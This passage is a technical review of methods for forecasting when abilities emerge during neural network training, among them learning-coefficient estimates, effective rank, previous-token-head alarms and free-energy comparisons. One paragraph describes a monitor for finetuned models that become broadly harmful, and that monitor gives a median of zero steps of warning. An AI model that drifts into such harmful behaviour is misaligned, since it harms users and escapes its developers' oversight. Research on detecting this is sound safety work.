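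Liu and colleagues explain such a delay more precisely for language models. They proved that once a model reaches the lowest possible loss, the randomness of small training batches slowly pushes it toward flatter solutions. For small learning rates, the number of steps this takes is proportional to $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so halving $\eta$ quadruples it. The proof requires the equally good solutions to form a smooth, connected surface. It also requires the randomness to persist at the minimum, as it does in language, where nobody can predict every word. In modular addition, that randomness disappears once the network fits every training pair exactly, so the result doesn't apply to grokking.

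## Five geometric measures compared on 120 emergence events

When small networks grokked modular addition, the estimated learning coefficient changed as they began to generalize, so it gave no clear advance warning. But those networks had only one task to learn. A developer would want advance warning while a network is learning many abilities at different times.

### Stages in a small language model

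Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of their language model and of a smaller transformer for linear regression. They placed a stage boundary wherever the curve went flat, which gave five stages in each model. In the language model, the stages were:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
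| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads began to find earlier occurrences of the current token, which helps the model copy what followed |
| After 17,000 | The group found no significant change |

The language model's loss curve doesn't clearly show these boundaries. The coefficient also fell in the third stage, just before the copying heads formed. Someone who already knew what that fall meant could have treated it as a warning. But the group describes the changes as coinciding with the stages and doesn't claim any lead time.

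Their method also couldn't give warnings during training in its current form, because the smoothed curve at any step depends on later checkpoints. The group acknowledges that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. The first four stages did appear with all five random seeds, although the last one split further in three of them.

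The coefficient's advantage is that researchers can use it without knowing in advance which ability to test for. In the regression model, it fell during two stages when the model got worse on unusually large inputs but kept improving on typical ones. A test with typical inputs would have shown only the improvement. Standard curvature measures missed three of the model's four boundaries.

### Eight tasks in one network

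In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) tested more directly which measures change before an ability appears. The tasks were copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones), addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three difficulty levels, and five transformers of 405,000 to 85 million parameters each trained on all 24 combinations at once, giving 120 emergence events. Billa counts these as only about 40 independent observations, because levels of the same task tend to behave alike.

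Billa saved about 206 checkpoints in each run of 100,000 steps and tested each checkpoint on 1,000 examples per combination. An ability counted as emerged once accuracy stayed above 10% for at least five checkpoints in a row.

That threshold is too low for some tasks. A network that has only learned to answer "odd" or "even" gets about half the parity questions right, and guessing a valid remainder on the easiest modular arithmetic would succeed about 29% of the time. Billa says that guessing scores below 1%, which is true of random characters but not of guesses in the right format. The recorded time for these tasks may therefore be when the network learned the answer format. That doesn't easily explain why the smallest network passed the threshold for 6-bit parity at step 600 but for 8-bit parity only at step 19,000, since guessing "odd" or "even" should have been enough for both.

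### Which measures changed first

The most successful precursor was the effective rank of the network's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for its inputs. Billa collected these from the last layer for 200 examples of a task and calculated how evenly they spread over different directions:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total spread. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

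To see which of two measures changed first, Billa shifted their records against each other by up to 20 checkpoints and found the shift at which their changes correlated most strongly. A measure counted as a precursor if, at that shift, its changes came before those in behavior and the correlation was stronger than 0.3.

| Measure | Share of cases in which it came first |
|---|---|
| Effective rank of representations | 86% |
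| Effective rank of the Fisher matrix (how many directions the gradients cover) | about 62% |
| Rank of the gradient covariance (how much gradients vary between batches) | about 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues (the steepest curvature of the loss) | 17% |
| Learning coefficient | 0% |

The first, second and last rows come from the smallest network. The paper lists computing requirements for the other two measures only on a set of public language models, so their rates may not be comparable with those three.

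The coefficient changed at the same checkpoint as behavior in 23 of the 24 combinations and later in the other one. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart up to step 10,000 and 500 steps apart from there to step 50,000, so the test could have missed a short lead. But effective rank led by a median of about 700 steps, so a similar lead in the coefficient should have been visible for most tasks. The coefficient was, however, higher for harder tasks.

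Billa's findings mostly agree with those of Hoogland and colleagues, who claimed only that their transitions coincided with changes in behavior. Billa presents the two studies as contrasting, describing Hoogland's transitions as coming before the changes in behavior.

Effective rank did less well in larger networks. It came first in 87.5% of cases at 1.8 million parameters, 37.5% at 7.4 million and 25% at 25 million. Billa attributes the decline to easy tasks, which larger networks learn within the first few hundred steps, while the representations of every task are collapsing into fewer directions. For the four hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication), the rates from the smallest network to the 25-million-parameter network were 100%, 100%, 75% and 75%. The last figure is inconsistent with the overall rate of 25%, because if three of the four hard tasks had a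 precursor, the rate for all eight tasks would be at least 37.5%.

Even a rate of 100% here wouldn't show that effective rank can warn developers of an emerging ability. Billa found the best shift from complete records, without setting a rule for when to issue a warning. Every ability also emerged in every network, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. Measuring effective rank also requires examples of the task, which a developer could use to test the ability directly by tracking accuracy and the log-probability of the right answers, as Billa did at every checkpoint.

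### Predicting the order

Billa also asked whether early measurements could predict which ability would come next. Effective rank dropped to a minimum within about 200 steps, and this minimum depended on the task. For modular arithmetic, it was close to 2 in all five networks, possibly because remainders can be arranged around a circle. For sorting and multiplication, it was higher in larger networks.

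Billa compared the order of these minimum values with the order in which abilities emerged. Effective rank gave the right order 88% of the time for pairs of one easy and one hard task, 78% for two hard tasks, and 27% for two easy ones. The 88% result isn't very useful, since the task descriptions are enough to tell easy tasks from hard ones. For pairs whose order reversed between model sizes, effective rank predicted the direction of the change only 26% of the time.

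The result for easy tasks may be weak evidence about effective rank, because these tasks had hardly any order of emergence to predict. In the 25-million-parameter network, copying, reversing and comparing all emerged at step 200 on the middle level.

These are the emergence steps for the hard tasks on that level:

| Task | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25M | 85M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
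| Modular arithmetic | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Sorting | 9,000 | 7,500 | 6,500 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Multiplication | 19,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |

Only addition changes rank, coming first in the smallest network and third in all the others. The reversal test therefore depends on very few independent cases among the hard tasks. A minimum that barely changes with model size, as in modular arithmetic, is also a poor basis for predicting a reversal between sizes.

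The 78% is also uncertain. Billa attributes it largely to sorting being the easiest of the hard tasks and multiplication the hardest, but sorting never comes first in this table. Sorting does come first in the paper's main summary, but that summary is labeled as the middle level and lists modular arithmetic and multiplication at their hardest level. If the calculation used those mixed figures, correcting them could change the percentage.

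### What the coefficient was not asked to do

Billa's result is evidence against using the coefficient as an alarm in a network that is learning many tasks, at least when the network is very small. Billa measured the coefficient only at the network's current position, so the result doesn't test whether it can be used to compare competing solutions.

Harder tasks have higher coefficients, which loosely fits the free energy formula. If two abilities reduce the loss equally, Bayesian inference should favor the less complex one first. To test this properly, someone could train separate networks on one task each, measure how much each task lowers the loss and raises the coefficient, and then predict the order in which a network trained on all eight tasks learns them. Billa's networks are small enough to make this practical.

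### How tightly to hold the random walk

The estimates depend on $\gamma$, the strength of the pull that keeps the random walk near its starting point. Billa used a much stronger pull than most other studies.

| Study | Pull $\gamma$ | Steps per walk |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 0.01 | 4,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Lakkapragada | 1 to 5 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language models | 100 to 300 | 200 |
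| Billa | 10,000 | 500 |

Billa says the settings follow Lau and colleagues' recommendations, but Furman and Lau set the pull to 1 in their tests on deep linear networks. The raw numbers aren't fully comparable, because the effect of the pull also depends on $n\beta$, the weight on the loss in the walk.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that shows why this matters. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $\mu_i$ in direction $i$, the estimate is

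$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i + \gamma}$$

With a weak pull, every direction that clearly affects the loss adds about ½, so the estimate is about half the number of effective parameters. With a very strong pull, each direction adds an amount proportional to its curvature, so the estimate measures total curvature. Suppose $n\beta$ is 100 and two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01. With $\gamma = 1$, they add 0.495 and 0.25. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, they add about 0.005 and 0.00005, so the second direction adds only about 1% as much as the first.

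Billa's settings could therefore have hidden a signal. If the estimates mostly measured curvature, they might have missed the kind of change that curvature missed in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. There is some evidence against this, since the estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with a normalized total of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, another measure of curvature. However, that total used only the 20 largest eigenvalues. Billa also repeated the estimate five times at three checkpoints and found that it varied by less than 5%, but we would expect a tightly held walk to give repeatable estimates whether or not they measure the right thing.

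If the pull is too weak, the walk can escape to a better solution. Hoogland and colleagues advise making the pull as weak as possible without allowing this, and they warn that settings suited to the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. Chen and colleagues found that a badly chosen step size can also cause an escape, which could be mistaken for a change in the network. Lau and colleagues add that the right step size differs between models and between regions of the same model. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers often depart from the theoretical value of $\beta$ because the walk then behaves better.

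There may be no pull that works for a large language model. Ji and colleagues tried the standard settings, with a pull of $\gamma = 100$, on Pythia-1B and several of its components. None of the 48 walks ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. With the smaller step size, the weights typically moved by about three times their usual size. Most of the estimates were negative, which the true coefficient cannot be. Keeping the weights' movement within about 5% of their usual size would take a pull of about 700,000, but the loss would then have almost no influence on the walk. Billa's pull would still be too weak to meet that 5% limit on Pythia-1B.

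Estimating the coefficient for Billa's smallest network took only about five GPU-hours in total, so it would be easy to check whether the settings mattered. Someone could repeat the estimate with a range of pull strengths and see whether changes in the coefficient still coincide with changes in accuracy.

### Public language-model checkpoints

Billa also measured effective rank in three Pythia models, using prompts for seven abilities such as arithmetic, factual recall and word analogies. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, effective rank fell by 50% to 75% within the first 64 to 128 training steps and then partly recovered, as it had in the small networks. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists the same fall and recovery, followed by a later decline, among earlier findings.

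But effective rank did not give a reliable warning of particular abilities. In the smaller of the two models, it changed after behavior did, and in the other the results were mixed. At 2.8 billion parameters, it showed nothing distinctive around step 65,000, when the model's arithmetic is known to change. Billa attributes this to Pythia learning from general text, while the small networks trained on the tasks used to measure them. The test was also weaker, with only 16 to 200 prompts per ability. For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is longer than the median lead in the smallest network.

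Billa didn't estimate the learning coefficient on Pythia, but Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared it with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. A solution with a higher coefficient should need finer rounding, because its parameters can change less before the loss rises. The relationship between the two measures was close to linear over much of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison. The fits leave out some checkpoints, but they are good evidence that the estimates contain information about complexity in large models. They don't show whether the estimates can predict when a particular ability will appear.

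Ji and colleagues came closer to testing that. They estimated the coefficient of each of Pythia-1B's 144 attention heads and other components at all 154 public checkpoints as the model learned to match brackets. They compared these estimates with how well a simple linear readout could recover the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the model's representations. The median correlation over the whole run was 0.75, or 0.60 after they adjusted for the general trend over time. But changes in the two between neighboring checkpoints correlated at only 0.05. The coefficient therefore followed the long-term trend but gave almost no information about when each improvement happened. Pythia-1B learned bracket matching gradually, so this wasn't a test on a sudden ability.

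## Forecasting when small transformers learn to copy from context

Copying from context is a better test of forecasting than bracket matching. Language models learn it abruptly, and researchers know which parts of the network do the copying. Small transformers also learn it within a few thousand steps, so an experimenter can train dozens of them and score a forecast on each.

### Two attention heads that work together

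A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied one kind, called induction heads, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a text mentions "Ada Novak" and later reaches "Ada" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Novak" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The group tests for these heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common word pairs doesn't help.

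To find "Novak", the head has to search for a position just after an "Ada", but a token's initial representation contains no information about its neighbors. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds that information by copying it from each token into the next position. Copying therefore needs two layers, and ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads. To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could search using both a token and its predecessor. One-layer models then learned to use their context, and two-layer models learned to do so earlier than they had without the change.

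In the group's ordinary models, this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th. Afterward, the gap stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training.

### A date calculated from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads form. If each training step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the number of steps is about

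$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the prediction is about 1,300 steps. Doubling the number of sequences cuts the number of steps by 23%, and doubling their length cuts it by 35%. Between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, model size made no significant difference. With steps converted into training tokens, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986.

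The training text also has to contain enough repetition. In one experiment with artificial text, 10% of tokens had occurred earlier in the sequence. Induction heads formed when the token after the first occurrence also followed the second at least 30% of the time, but not when it did so only 10% or 20% of the time.

This formula has the big advantage of being usable before training starts, but it predicts the same time for every run with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each and found little variation between seeds of the same configuration. Howe tried to predict this remaining variation.

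### Thirty networks that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and many passages repeat. The distance between repeats varied, so a network couldn't copy by always looking back a fixed number of positions. Howe counted the ability to copy as present once a network's advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 units of loss, or about seven times the probability for the right token, and stayed there for two tests in a row.

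Another 15 networks could not learn to copy. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. These blocked runs made it possible to measure false alarms.

The 30 networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's previous-token rule raises an alarm when a head in the first layer puts at least 10% of its attention on the previous token. The loss rule raises an alarm when the training loss falls below a threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight to make the rule perform as well as possible. Both rules ranked the networks equally well from earliest to latest to learn copying, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the previous-token rule gave a median of 975 steps of warning, about 15% of the time the networks took to learn copying, while the loss rule gave a median of 50 and was 25 steps late in at least one run.

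The loss rule probably ranks the networks so well because repeated passages make up much of this language, which makes the loss drop visibly when a network starts copying. We wouldn't expect most abilities of a large language model to lower the loss as visibly.

Tracking partial success didn't help with forecasting in this experiment either. The networks' copying scores showed a small rise before the main jump, but the timing of the two had a correlation of −0.03. A continuous score can therefore improve without indicating when the ability will emerge.

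Howe then used the alarm to predict an interval for the event. In the first 15 networks, the event came 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it also fell within this range in all of the other 15. Without changing the rule, Howe then applied it once to each of two new configurations.

| Configuration | Events inside the interval | Median warning | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
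| Original | 15 of 15 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same kind | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

These are good results for a rule that nobody adjusted to the new runs, but the samples are small. An interval that contained only 80% of events in the long run would still contain at least 19 of 20 about 7% of the time.

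### A language that fools the alarm

The first set of blocked runs was an easy test because the previous-token heads that Howe had expected to cause false alarms never formed. The language in these runs had no repetition and only the current token mattered, so a network gained nothing by looking at the previous one.

So Howe built a language in which the next token depends partly on the previous one, which makes a previous-token head useful even to a network that can't learn to copy. In this language, the simple alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

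A combined rule fixed the problem by raising an alarm only if the previous-token score and the early copying score are both high in the same test. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and ranked 10 normal runs perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe chose the rule before seeing the results, but based it on knowledge of how the two heads work together. For an ability whose mechanism is unknown, a forecaster wouldn't know which second signal to require.

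Across all of Howe's experiments, the appropriate rule for each language gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Even if those runs were fully independent, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

### How the warning time changes

The fixed interval stopped working when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But the alarm still came at about the same fraction of the way to the event, with a median of 0.843 over 80 runs. That gives

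$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\, t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time and tested it at a new learning rate, where it contained all five events.

This rule applies more widely, but it is much less precise. In the original experiment, a typical alarm came near step 5,500, so the new interval would run from about 6,100 to 7,500. That is about 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 for the old interval and 1,750 for the whole range of emergence times. To distinguish one seed from another, a forecaster still has to calibrate the rule on several runs with the same settings. Nobody has explained why the fraction is about 0.84 or shown whether it holds for other abilities.

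Public language models provide some evidence beyond these tiny networks. Howe examined seven sets of checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another open model family, and found that previous-token heads always formed before copying. For example, after a billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but no advantage on repeated sequences. The 70-million-parameter Pythia later lost much of its induction ability, so predicting when copying starts would not show whether it lasts.

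### Scoring rules learned from failed forecasts

Several promising methods failed in Howe's first experiments, which used 466 grokking runs. Weight size predicted grokking well in ordinary runs, but its median warning fell to zero when an intervention held the weights at a fixed size. A forecaster that combined several signals had given 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms, but it failed under the same intervention. The intervention changed the extra signals that had suppressed false alarms.

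Another measure, which used no labels, appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms in new runs under rules fixed in advance, and further analysis showed that it was mostly detecting which runs had received an intervention.

Defining the event was also difficult. Howe at first counted an ability as present once its score reached half of the run's maximum, so one unusually high score late in the run could move the event to a different step. An absolute threshold avoids this, and a forecaster can apply it before the run ends.

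An alarm in a blocked run may be correct if the run stopped too early, because the run may have been about to acquire the ability. Howe therefore separates such runs from those that learned the wrong structure or could never succeed. The protocol also requires at least five negative runs in both the data used to choose a threshold and the data used to test it, because an earlier attempt with only one negative run produced a meaningless limit on false alarms.

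Scoring lead time can change how useful a monitor looks. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful while training on a narrow task. Its monitor is a good detector, with only five false alarms, all in runs that later became harmful. But in the 24 runs where the times of both the alarm and the onset of harm were available, the alarm came early in four, late in four and exactly on time in 16, so the median warning was zero steps.

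Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before each test, but not with an independent registry. Some predictions failed. Howe originally planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, but they tied on that measure. Howe reports the tie as a failure and added lead time to the comparison afterward.

### Abilities that arrive at random times, or never

In Howe's networks, a forecaster who guessed step 6,525 for every seed would have been off by at most 875 steps. The timing of other kinds of copying varies much more.

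*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compares ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. The model receives a string, followed by the same string without its last token, and has to predict that token. At the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned the task, but at points scattered through training. At smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it. Even small models learned a simpler task, finishing a word that had appeared earlier, early in training.

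Even within one run, different examples of the same task could become solvable at different steps, so the researchers defined each emergence time by a single prompt.

The variation also limits what a previous-token head can predict. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes and found that previous-token heads appeared around step 1,000 in all of them. A warning based on these heads would therefore come at about the same time in every run, even though the ability to repeat a long string arrives at very different times. Trott's checkpoints were too far apart to show small differences between seeds, but any such differences would have to predict much larger ones later to be useful for forecasting.

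In the ten-seed comparison, the researchers copied attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the preceding one, which recovered most of the jump. They tried each head separately, then combined the 16 with the largest effects. Transferring more heads raised the correct token's probability further. Repetition required both a previous-token head and a copying head. The rest of the earlier network could already use the right information once attention supplied it.

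The measured effect is probably somewhat inflated, because the heads were chosen by their effect on the same prompt. The method also can't be used to forecast the ability, since it needs attention patterns from a checkpoint that already has it.

Experiments with artificial tasks suggest why the timing is random. In one, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and the network had to find which 3. It learned the outputs one at a time in sudden jumps, and the order and timing of the jumps changed with the random seed. When the researchers pushed attention toward the right bits, the jumps disappeared and the network learned almost immediately. Adding attention heads also sped up learning. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a larger model has more chances to find the pattern.

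This is a problem for any forecast that gives a single training step per configuration, whether it comes from Aoyama's formula, a scaling law or a loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found. Suppose seven of ten runs learn a task between steps 20,000 and 120,000, and three never learn it. A forecast of step 60,000 could match the average of the successful runs and still be little help in planning the next run. A better forecast would give the chance that the ability appears by each step and the chance that it never appears.

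Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about model size. On an addition task, transformers with too few layers never handled numbers longer than those in their training data. Some seeds succeeded with three layers, but most succeeded only in deeper networks. The smallest model that can learn a task may therefore be much smaller than the first one a developer sees succeed. They recommend forecasting the probability that a run succeeds separately from the score of a successful run.

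The repeated runs needed to measure those probabilities may not exist for larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three models with about a billion parameters, each with only one seed.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a blog post by the ten-seed comparison's first author, argues that nobody can predict exactly when an ability will appear in a single run. Howe's result is a counterexample for one ability in small networks, but only once the run's previous-token head has begun to form. The extra Pythia seeds would allow a harder test. Their induction heads form between two neighboring checkpoints, too fast to measure differences between seeds, but long-string copying is spread over many checkpoints. Someone could look for a signal inside those models that predicts which seeds learn to copy long strings early, late or never.

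### Calculating when a copy head should form

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated when a network should develop the first half of the copying mechanism. Their network has one layer and one attention head. It receives sequences of random tokens and has to output the previous token at each position. They call the resulting previous-token head a copy head.

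The horizontal axis here is the number of training sequences $P$, not the number of steps. For each $P$, the theory asks which attention pattern has the most Bayesian weight. It describes the pattern with two numbers:

$$G = c_{\text{pool}}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_{\text{copy}}\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}$$

$G$ is the table of attention weights and $L$ is the sequence length. The all-ones table $\mathbf{1}$ spreads attention evenly over the sequence, while $G^*$ puts all of it on the previous token. By averaging directly over the network's weights, without a learning coefficient, the group derived a formula for the negative logarithm of each pattern's Bayesian weight. This quantity plays the same role as free energy. The prior favors weak attention patterns, the data favor copying, and the influence of the data grows with $P$.

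The result depends on the type of attention. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, in which the weights are positive and add up to 1. With softmax, the formula has two low points, one for nearly even attention and one for copying, and the preferred pattern jumps when copying becomes the lower of the two. With linear attention, a simplified version without softmax, the network starts to spread its attention evenly and then shifts gradually toward copying.

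With $V$ different tokens, the required number of sequences grows roughly as follows:

| Change | Growth with $L$ and $V$ | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax: even attention to copying | $L(\ln L)^2$ | sudden jump |
| Linear: no use of context to even attention | $V^2$ | continuous, with a definite starting point |
| Linear: even attention to copying | $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ | gradual |

Longer sequences therefore require more data for copying, whereas in Aoyama's formula they make copying emerge earlier. Aoyama and colleagues point out that longer texts make the search harder but also provide more tokens and more repetition in each training step. In their language models, the extra tokens and repetition appear to outweigh the harder search.

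Lavie and colleagues tested the theory with sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of five. They trained ten networks at each of 14 values of $P$. With softmax attention, the loss dropped sharply at about 300 sequences, as predicted. The attention patterns also matched the theory closely, and the drop moved as expected when they changed the sequence length or the vocabulary.

The agreement was less exact for linear attention. The formula predicts the first change at about 23 sequences, but the group reports that it happened at about 100 in the experiments. The later shift toward copying was gradual, as predicted. Some of these networks got stuck at a higher loss, and the group left them out of the comparison with ordinary training. The theory therefore describes successful runs but does not give the probability that a run succeeds.

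The group also compared the theory with samples from the Bayesian posterior, but started the sampling from networks already trained in the ordinary way. If the sampler stayed near those networks, this would be weaker evidence than two independent tests. The networks trained from scratch at each $P$ are more convincing. Their task was also easier than that of Chen and colleagues' autoencoders, which would have had to leave one established solution for another.

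Lavie and colleagues conclude that the jump in softmax attention has no precursor, so monitoring can't anticipate it. But they compared networks trained on different amounts of data, which doesn't rule out a warning sign during a single run. Their formula also predicts where the jump occurs, at least for a task this simple. The copy head in their theory is the same kind of head that Howe used as a precursor. Monitoring can still use it to anticipate the induction head that depends on it, even if the copy head itself forms without warning.

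## Where the four methods give different predictions

Lavie and colleagues could calculate when a copy head should form because they knew the competing attention patterns in advance. A forecaster with that kind of knowledge could make predictions that the simpler methods can't, as a hypothetical example shows.

### Three solutions with fixed losses

Suppose a network can solve a task in three ways. Solution A has a loss of 1.00 and a learning coefficient of 10, B has 0.90 and 30, and C has 0.88 and 130. We can compare them with the free energy formula, leaving out the constants:

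$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

The free energies of A and B are equal when $0.10\,n = 20 \log n$, near $n = 1{,}457$, and B has the lower free energy above that point. B and C have equal free energies when $0.02\,n = 100 \log n$, so C has the lowest free energy above about $n = 54{,}500$.

Now keep all three losses and lower only C's coefficient, as might happen in an architecture that can express C more easily.

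| C's learning coefficient | First switch | Second switch |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | A to B near 1,457 | B to C near 54,500 |
| 40 | A to B near 1,457 | B to C near 4,170 |
| 32 | A to C near 1,317 | none |

Below a coefficient of 34, B is never preferred. At 34, going from A to C lowers the loss by 0.12 for 24 units of complexity, the same rate as B's 0.10 for 20 units.

The three losses are the same in every row, so nobody could distinguish these histories by loss alone. The difference matters if, for example, only B works on new kinds of input. In that case, the first network has this ability from about 1,457 to 54,500 examples, the second has it until about 4,170, and the third never has it.

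A loss threshold would give the wrong prediction for the third network. In the first network, the ability appears as the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90, so a forecaster might put the threshold at 0.95. The third network's loss also falls past 0.95, but the network goes straight to C. This is probably the clearest disagreement between the two methods, although it may be rare in practice. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced the transformer with Mamba, the relation between general loss and benchmark loss hardly changed.

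The dates are sensitive to small errors in loss. If C's loss were 0.89 instead of 0.88, the switch at 54,500 would move to about 116,700, so an error of about 1% in one loss more than doubles the date. A 10% error in C's coefficient would move the date by only about 14%. A forecast based on complexity also needs a very accurate forecast of loss.

### A sharp change on a continuous measure

Around the first switch, the odds of solution B against solution A go from 1:20 to 20:1 within about 70 examples. Suppose networks at A give the right answer to some question a probability of 0.1, and networks at B give it 0.9. The posterior-weighted average of this probability then rises from 0.14 to 0.86 over the same examples.

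This calculation doesn't use exact match or a cutoff, so re-scoring the task would not remove the jump. Murfet explained to Filan that a Bayesian learner's loss on new examples exceeds its minimum by about $\lambda/n$. By this estimate, the loss would also fall abruptly at the switch, from 1.007 to 0.921. On a task that depends on a single switch like this, the metric account predicts a smooth curve under a good continuous score, while the free energy formula predicts a steep one.

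A steep curve doesn't prove that a model switched from one solution to another. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly developed copying behavior. The heads' contributions were mostly additive, and the sharp change appeared only in their combined effect.

A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus*, the post introducing a research organization that works on singular learning theory, raises a similar objection. The commenter suspects that copying heads produce an S-shaped loss curve because several parts have to work together, without any change in a free energy minimum. Suppose an ability's strength is the product of the strengths of two parts, which each grow from 0.01 to 1. When both parts reach 0.1, the ability is only at 0.01, so most of the visible improvement comes at the end.

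The theory also has to explain why the loss curves of large language models look so smooth. Murfet guesses that a large model learns many unrelated things at once. While one part of the network makes no progress on a hard pattern, another is steadily memorizing the names of US presidents, so the average loss keeps falling.

A smooth average loss curve could hide many sudden gains in ability. Suppose a model suddenly acquires 1,000 abilities, each of which lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token in a thousand. Each gain then lowers the average loss by only 0.0005. If the gains are spread over the whole run, the average falls by 0.5 in steps too small to see. Murfet expects only changes that affect nearly every kind of input, such as learning to use context, to show up in the average curve.

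The same argument might explain why MMLU scores climb gradually after the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found. The test covers 57 subjects, so scores could depend on many abilities that each emerge suddenly but affect only a few questions. One way to check would be to plot the probability of the right answer to individual questions at closely spaced checkpoints.

### The methods side by side

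| | Scaling law | Loss threshold | Continuous metric | Complexity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compute and results of weaker models | Checkpoints on both sides of the threshold | Answers or probabilities of weaker models | Loss and learning coefficient of every candidate solution |
| Output | Loss or score at a given compute | Loss at which the ability starts | A smoother curve to extend | Preferred solution at each number of examples |
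| Date | Yes, in compute | Yes, with a scaling law for loss | Only by extending the curve | In examples, not training steps |
| Order of abilities | From separate forecasts for each task | From thresholds already observed | From separate forecasts for each task | Yes, from loss reduction per unit of complexity |
| Skipped solutions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lost abilities | Only if the decline has begun | Only with a second observed threshold | Only if the decline has begun | Yes, if the later solution lacks the ability |
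| Evidence against it | Scores outside the forecast range | Equal loss and recipe, different abilities | Jumps that remain in good continuous scores | Training that visits solutions in another order |

The last entry for complexity would refute only the assumption that training follows Bayesian preference, not the free energy formula. Wang and Murfet call that assumption a hypothesis rather than a theorem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* assumes less, because it uses the learning coefficient only to rank solutions with nearly equal loss and treats the timing as dependent on the training process.

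These methods can also work together, because a loss threshold may result from a switch between solutions. In the first invented network, the threshold lies between 1.00 and 0.90 because solutions A and B have those losses. A developer could use complexity estimates to predict which solutions will appear and in what order, and a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach their losses. Continuous scores would then show whether the switch had begun, and the coefficients would show when an old threshold no longer applies, for instance after a change of architecture. Nobody has yet shown that this combination forecasts better than a scaling law and a threshold alone.

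### What proponents claim

Proponents of singular learning theory have mostly been careful about forecasting. In 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* set out the hope that finding and explaining such transitions "could pave a road to evaluation tools" for stopping dangerous abilities before they develop. According to the post, the strongest criticism of this plan was that nobody yet knew how common such transitions are or whether they make a good target for safety work.

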